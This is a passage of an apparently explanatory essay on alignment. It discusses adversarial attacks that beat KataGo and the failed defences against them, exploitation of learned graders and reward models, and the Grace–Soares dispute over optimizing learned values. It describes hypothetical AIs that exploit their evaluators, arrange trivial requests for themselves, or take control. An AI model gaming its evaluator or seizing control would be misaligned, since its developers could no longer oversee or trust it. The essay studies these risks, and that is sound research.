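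The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, and 72% of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs. For most of a typical game, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was above 99%, and it often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

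Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the game records. Without help from a computer, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Shin said he could not be confident of doing so consistently.

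### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang's group trained it further and it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

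The table combines results from Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI that is the source of the 27% figure. The researchers usually trained a new adversary for each defence, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
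| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence worked against the attacks it was trained on, or increased the compute needed to train new ones, but none stopped a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks still used rings, differing in size or in the stones inside them in ways a human player would find unimportant. One instead induced the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

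The transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional design is not the cause of the vulnerability, though a deeper transformer might do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining both designs judged rings more accurately. Tseng and colleagues describe such a hybrid as more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable.

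They suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. Unlike Fujimoto's agents, KataGo can try its moves, but trying a move corrects an overestimate only if a bad result follows, and an opponent with the same blind spot will not attack a vulnerable ring.

KataGo's errors are a clear case of misperception. It entered lost positions because it evaluated them as won, and its estimate dropped once its search found the capture. The estimate of a 99% chance of winning was also within the natural range, since it is ordinary for a strong player who is far ahead. These errors did as much harm as a preference for losing would have, but they need a different fix.

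### Can an agent avoid fooling itself?

KataGo and Fujimoto's agents always act on their evaluators' estimates and have no way to check whether a high estimate is wrong. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a well-built agent does not have to work this way.

Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds. In one design, an actor proposes plans, a grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and the actor's goal is to get the highest estimate. A plan that gets the highest estimate by exploiting the grader's mistakes fully achieves that goal. The actor therefore has a reason to look for those mistakes, even if training gave it exactly the goal its developers intended. In the other design, the agent's goal is to make diamonds, and it uses its estimates only to work out how. A plan that would raise the estimate without producing diamonds doesn't advance this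 goal.

Turner also argued that an agent's values shape which plans it considers. Someone who wants to cheer up a friend thinks of a visit or a phone call, and does not score every possible sequence of movements. An agent that chooses among three plans will overrate its choice by far less than one that chooses among a million. The agent can also evaluate how widely to search. If it knows that its estimates contain errors, it can predict that an unlimited search will find a plan that scores well because of them, and decide against such a search. Dieters do something similar when they keep ice cream out of the house.

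One objection critics raise is that comparing only a few plans offers little protection if an earlier process has already selected them. For example, even a single answer from a policy trained on a reward model's scores can be over-optimized. If an agent has learned to think of plans that its evaluator rates highly, its first plan may be as overrated as the best of a million random ones.

Another objection is that the agent has to recognize the inputs that would fool it using the same judgement they fool. It can't work out which of its estimates are wrong just from the fact that some are. KataGo's 99% estimate gave no sign that this ring was different from a safe group. General caution about unfamiliar situations would help, as the conservative agents show, but it would also rule out some good plans.

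Critics also point out that searching more widely usually produces better results. With more visits, KataGo plays better and is somewhat harder for the adversary to beat. If planning is this useful, developers will build systems that search for high-scoring plans, and those systems will need evaluators that are harder to fool. Turner's argument allows for planning, since an agent can compare plans without making the estimate its goal. But it is less reassuring about a system whose developers keep increasing the amount of search.

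The deepest disagreement is about whether the second design only moves the problem. Developers no longer need to build a grader that cannot be tricked, but they must train an agent to value diamonds rather than something that merely correlated with diamonds in training. Turner answers that the first design can fail even when both the actor and the grader turn out as intended, whereas an agent that really values diamonds will try to make them. This is an advantage of the second design, but it does not show that anyone knows how to train such an agent.

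His argument also applies much better to misperception than to superstimuli. An agent that values diamonds has a reason to avoid being deceived by glass. But if training left it with a taste for sparkle, it may know that the glass is glass and still prefer it to a duller diamond. Its developers would call this an error, but the agent would have no reason of its own to avoid it.

The two sides mostly have different systems in mind. The worry about self-deception fits agents that maximize a fixed evaluator, such as KataGo and the agents that learn from records. Their designers added whatever caution these systems have. Turner describes an agent that knows its own weaknesses and can choose how to make decisions. Agents built on language models are closer to this, because they can consider a few plans in words and take account of a warning about the optimizer's curse. It is still unknown whether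 they would act on such a warning. The models that kept choosing euphoric images from unmarked options had received no warning, so their choices do not answer that question.

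## The dispute over the "maximally face-like" image

An agent that searches widely for the option it rates highest needs ratings that stay accurate at the extremes. In 2022 Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, and Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author, disagreed about what this means for AI goals. Grace pointed out that networks trained on faces produce complete, normal-looking faces. Soares replied that the most face-like image a network can find doesn't look human. Both observations are largely correct, because they concern different uses of a network. The remaining dispute is over which use an advanced AI would resemble.

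### A face without a nose

Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by an AI that lacks a single component of human values can lose nearly all its worth. An AI that cared about pleasant experiences but had no equivalent of boredom might fill the future with one optimized experience, repeated forever. On this view, an AI with almost the right goals could be as bad as one with entirely wrong goals.

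Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed gaps in the standard argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence, including one in this step. She wrote that someone could just as well call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. But networks that learn to imitate faces don't make mistakes like leaving out the nose.

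As evidence, she linked to pictures from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a random list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The discriminator learns to distinguish these pictures from real photographs, and the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. Neither network is programmed with facts about faces, such as that they have noses.

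If training can capture the many details of a face without a list of them, perhaps it can capture human values the same way. This is a good reply to the worry that an AI will lack some vital value because its developers forgot to mention it. But Grace's evidence consists of typical outputs, so it doesn't directly address Soares's question about an extreme one.

### Soares's objection and the replies

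Ronny Fernandez asked Soares on Twitter for his reaction to the essay. Soares's reply included the line "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that he accepted that AIs can work out what a face is, but thought that asking for the most face-like thing possible would produce something not very human. He said this was one of many objections. Another was that developers may be unable to make an AI's goal refer to a human concept at all.

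Critics thought Soares's request was confused. One thought "the most face-like image" naturally meant the image at the densest point of the generator's latent distribution. This critic generated that image with StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN for faces, by setting every number in the latent code to zero, and got an ordinary face. If Soares meant the image that maximizes a classifier's or discriminator's score, the critic saw no reason to care, because nobody generates faces that way.

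Soares's defenders answered that someone who wants a really good essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most probable one. They argued that an agent pursuing a goal is in the same position, because it uses its values to choose among possible outcomes. It therefore resembles the search for a maximum more than the generator, and its values have to withstand that search.

One defender compared the two networks in a GAN with the actor and critic in reinforcement learning, where an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. If the developers stop supplying labels, the critic stops improving, and the actor can learn to exploit its errors. Gao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they optimized answers against a fixed reward model.

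Some of Grace's readers thought this missed her point. She had claimed that learned models of complex things leave out nothing important, which can be true even if every face classifier is easy to fool. These readers also doubted that alignment requires an evaluator that can withstand an arbitrarily capable adversary.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied to the essay point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argue that existing work already answers some of Grace's objections, and that others don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument. They use "goal-directedness" to mean the ability to achieve objectives reliably, and consider it more dangerous when the objectives are more complex. A system can be goal-directed in this sense without computing a separate score and maximizing it. But any system that reliably achieves a difficult objective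 must reject the great majority of possible plans, so how well it judges unusual plans still matters.

### The densest point is not a typical sample

The critics and defenders were discussing three operations. Suppose a generative model assigns each picture x a density p(x), which is high where the model would generate many pictures, and a classifier assigns x a score s(x) for how strongly the picture indicates a face.

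- Sampling draws pictures at random, with denser regions supplying more of them in proportion to their size.
- Finding the densest point means searching for the single x with the highest p(x).
- Maximizing the classifier means searching for the x with the highest s(x), whatever its density.

It is easy to assume that the densest point must look like a typical sample, but in a space with many dimensions it usually doesn't. Take a latent code z of 512 numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The density of a code is proportional to

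e^(−‖z‖²/2)

where ‖z‖ is its length, so the densest code consists entirely of zeros. But each squared number averages 1, so the squared length averages 512 and the typical length is about 22.6. More than 99.9% of codes have lengths between 20 and 25.

The density at zero is about 10¹¹¹ times the density at the typical length, yet fewer than one code in 10⁷⁰ has less than half that length, because the region near the centre is so small. Halving the radius of a ball in 512 dimensions divides its volume by 2⁵¹², which more than outweighs the higher density.

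If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. In practice nobody will ever see it, because so many sequences have about 600 heads. Text behaves similarly. One of Soares's defenders remarked that the most probable essay would be a single word or, with an adjustment for length, one word repeated over and over.

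The ordinary face from the all-zero code is therefore weak evidence about what the densest *picture* looks like. It shows only that the generator works well at one unusual point, and a generator can map some codes closer together and others further apart. For example, if a generator turns a single number z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, into a brightness of eᶻ, the densest code is 0, which gives a brightness of 1, but the densest brightness is about 0.37. A GAN like this one also doesn't define a density over all possible pictures, since 512 numbers can reach only a thin slice of a space with millions of dimensions.

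### Cartoons and blurs

Diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, do provide such a density. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (ICLR 2025), Karczewski and colleagues steered these models towards images with much higher density than ordinary samples. They often found cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which they searched, even when the training data contained neither.

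The 512-number example suggests why. Suppose a photograph includes a patch of wall with 10,000 pixels, whose brightnesses vary slightly, independently and normally around the same grey. The version of the patch with the highest probability density is perfectly even. Its density is about e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph of the patch, because any particular texture is only one of a vast number of equally plausible ones. A picture with all its texture smoothed out this way looks like a drawing.

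This result counts against the critic who expected the densest output to be ordinary. It also supports a general point in Soares's favor, that maximizing a quantity a network has learned can produce something absent from its training data, even when the network's samples look normal. But it doesn't support his specific claim, because density measures how expected a picture is, and a denser picture need not be more face-like. A smooth drawing of a face may also keep its eyes, nose and mouth, which were the features Grace cared about.

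Soares's claim fits the maximum of a classifier's score better, since searching for that maximum in a standard image network yields noise. Adding a regularizer or using a robust network can make the result recognizable, but not necessarily a convincing human face. The people in this exchange did not run the search on a face classifier.

One commenter suspected that an image optimized for a particular person's face-detecting circuitry would look just as grotesque. Bladon and Bent's image for the human face area, which has eye-like patches and jaw outlines, gives some support to this, though it rests on a model's prediction. If the commenter is right, people value human faces even though their brains respond most strongly to something inhuman. They have no way to find that image and may not want to. Soares's defenders can accept this and reply that people do pursue extremes once they have the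 means, as the sucralose industry shows.

### How far from the ordinary?

Sampling and maximizing are two ends of a scale. In a method called classifier guidance, a program draws each picture x with a probability proportional to

p(x) · e^(w·s(x))

where w sets the strength of the score. At w = 0 this is plain sampling, and as w grows, the score matters more and the density less.

Suppose x is a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1, and its score is x itself. The guided samples have mean w and the same variance. At w = 1, 16% of ordinary samples exceed the average guided sample. At w = 3, about one in 740 does, and at w = 5, about one in 3.5 million. The same formula describes the best possible policy under a KL penalty, with w equal to 1/λ, so developers who weaken the penalty on a chatbot are increasing w.

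A critic of Soares suggested that an AI could plan by having one network generate realistic futures while an evaluator tilts the selection towards good ones. The critic conceded that if the evaluator gets too much weight, the plans score higher but become less realistic. But with the right weight, the system would never need to find the plan that the evaluator scores highest.

A defender replied that this works for faces because faces are common in the training pictures, so the program gives up little quality by staying close to them. They predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces under guidance, and argued that good futures may be just as absent from past experience. The critic answered that people have little trouble planning for strange futures, and that developers can retrain the planning network on its own plans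 to widen the range of plans it rates as realistic.

Suppose a fraction b of ordinary plans is disastrous in a way that the evaluator misses. If an AI picks at random from the best-rated fraction q of ordinary plans, the chance of disaster is at most b/q. If one plan in a million is disastrous and the AI picks from the best-rated tenth, the risk is at most one in 100,000, however much the evaluator overrates the disastrous plans. If the task is so hard that the AI must pick from the best-rated millionth, the bound rises to 1 and offers no protection.

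Modest selection is therefore safe even with a flawed evaluator, provided that ordinary plans are mostly safe. Elsewhere in his reply, Soares dismissed systems that would work this way, saying that narrow systems that do not optimize could exist but would not matter. His position depends on the claim that the AIs that matter will attempt things no ordinary plan could achieve, which we can't test with pictures of faces.

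### Recognizing a value and having it

Yudkowsky had an earlier version of this argument with the AI researcher Bill Hibbard. Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that developers should then base the machines' values on this learned recognition. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence built to value smiles would cover everything it could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied in 2006 that such a machine would recognize expressions better than any human and would not be fooled by tiny pictures.

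Hibbard assumed the misperception reading in his reply, whereas Yudkowsky meant the superstimulus reading. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI would know that nobody was happy but would make the pictures anyway, because its training had led it to value them. A more accurate detector prevents only the kind of failure that Hibbard was discussing.

Several people objected to Grace that nobody seriously doubted an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. Others pointed out that in 2008 Yudkowsky had called the real problem "one of communication", because no set of training examples could fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". If he meant that, networks' success at learning subtle categories from examples answers part of his original argument.

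Grace's analogy can still hold despite the objection if an AI learns a good model of human values while developers can still change its goals, because they could then use that model to set those goals. A defender of Yudkowsky doubted that this would happen in time, since an AI that fully understands what people mean by goodness may already be too capable for anyone to change. Face generators show that a network can learn a complex category well before it is dangerous, but they have no goals, so they don't show how to turn a learned category into a goal.

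The analogy is also weak because people are much worse at recognizing good plans than faces, especially when the plans involve unfamiliar technology. People recognize faces easily and almost always agree about them, so the labels on face pictures are nearly all correct. A network trained on people's judgements of plans may reproduce those judgements perfectly and so favour plans that look excellent but turn out badly. A commenter objected that people aren't perfect at recognizing faces either, but conceded that they are much better at that than at recognizing good worlds.

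### Carlsmith's lower standard

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that an AI can be alien in the way image classifiers are and still be safe. Adversarial examples fool classifiers but would not fool a person, so classifiers evidently don't sort pictures as people do. Yet they can be reliable enough for many practical uses. In Carlsmith's view, following instructions safely likewise demands less of an AI than having values that remain good under extreme optimization.

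Suppose someone asks an AI to book a flight. Thousands of ways to do this are acceptable, and the AI has to find one and recognize that stealing a ticket is unacceptable. It doesn't have to rank every possible future. Its evaluations of most conceivable worlds could be absurd without affecting the booking, as long as the AI never tries to bring those worlds about.

A classifier's reliability depends on who chooses its inputs. A filter that misjudges one ordinary picture in a million is excellent for sorting holiday photographs, but may be useless against someone who can search for its errors. KataGo was reliable enough to beat nearly every human player until an adversary searched for its blind spots. Carlsmith's comparison is therefore most convincing when nobody is searching hard for the AI's errors, or when other safeguards limit what a searcher can do.

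Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a superintelligence would do the searching itself. It would invent new options, as food chemists did for human taste, and choose among them by its own preferences. This would move the world to extremes even if people made only ordinary requests. Years of reliable service under ordinary conditions would be weak evidence of how the AI would behave at those extremes.

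One response, based on Carlsmith's distinction, is that the AI pushes the world to extremes only if it uses its power to satisfy its own preferences. An AI that reliably follows instructions, and declines to take control when it could, may have strange preferences elsewhere in its network that never affect anything. People would still decide how far to change the world and could stop to check the results. Turner's agent is also restrained, but only by its wish not to be deceived. Carlsmith's kind of restraint would also have to hold against strange preferences that the agent endorses.

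Safety then depends on this restraint, which training has to instil like any other disposition. An AI that had learned to value completed instructions might prefer a stream of trivial requests that it had arranged to receive over the difficult requests people actually make. To be safe, it would have to recognize that nobody had asked it to arrange this, and refrain. That judgement is much easier than ranking all possible futures, but the AI must get it right the first time it has a real opportunity to take control, and developers can only imitate such an opportunity in training.

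People may also give instructions that lead to the extremes. If a government tells an AI to redesign its economy within a year, no familiar plan will do, and an obedient AI will have to judge outcomes far outside its experience. Carlsmith's lower standard is enough if people mostly ask for things whose results they can check, but competition between companies or states could make it hard for them to limit themselves to such requests.

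### Which premises the evidence can reach

Each side needs several premises, and experiments with optimized inputs bear on them very unevenly.

| Premise | Who needs it | What optimized inputs can show |
|---|---|---|
| A learned evaluation gives its top ratings to things its developers would reject | Yudkowsky and Soares | A great deal about classifiers and reward models, less about an agent's goals |
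| The AI would still prefer those things if it perceived them correctly | Yudkowsky and Soares | Something, if the system makes choices with accurate information |
| A powerful AI will search hard enough to reach them | Yudkowsky and Soares | Little, because the experimenter usually supplies the search |
| Training captures what matters in the situations an AI will meet | Grace and Carlsmith | That exceptions exist, but not how often they will arise |
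| An AI can be useful without extreme optimization | Carlsmith and Soares's critics | Almost nothing |
| An AI's restraint holds when someone searches for exceptions | Carlsmith, wherever adversaries are present | A great deal, if researchers attack the restraint directly |

Of Yudkowsky and Soares's premises, the one in the top row has the best evidence. Networks trained for different purposes have given extreme scores to things that their developers would reject, though Christian and colleagues' search over single words shows that the highest-scoring option can also be sensible. The premise about search needs a different kind of argument. Fujimoto's agents and KataGo search for options that they rate highly, but their designers built them to do so. Whether future developers will build AIs that search much harder depends on what customers want, what competitors do, and how well cautious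 systems perform.

Grace and Carlsmith have plenty of evidence that trained networks work well on familiar inputs. An adversarial example doesn't refute them, since a classifier can be accurate on every picture it will receive and still fail on one an attacker designed. To challenge them, a critic has to show that a deployed AI will encounter such inputs, whether by accident, from an attacker or through its own planning.

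If someone met Soares's challenge with a classifier whose highest-scoring image was a perfectly human face, this would prove that training can produce a well-behaved maximum for one category on which people agree. The developers might have achieved it by deciding in advance which changes to a picture count as small, and nobody knows how to specify the equivalent for a plan that would reshape an economy. A grotesque image wouldn't settle the dispute either, because it would show what the classifier scores highest but not that any agent would try to produce it.
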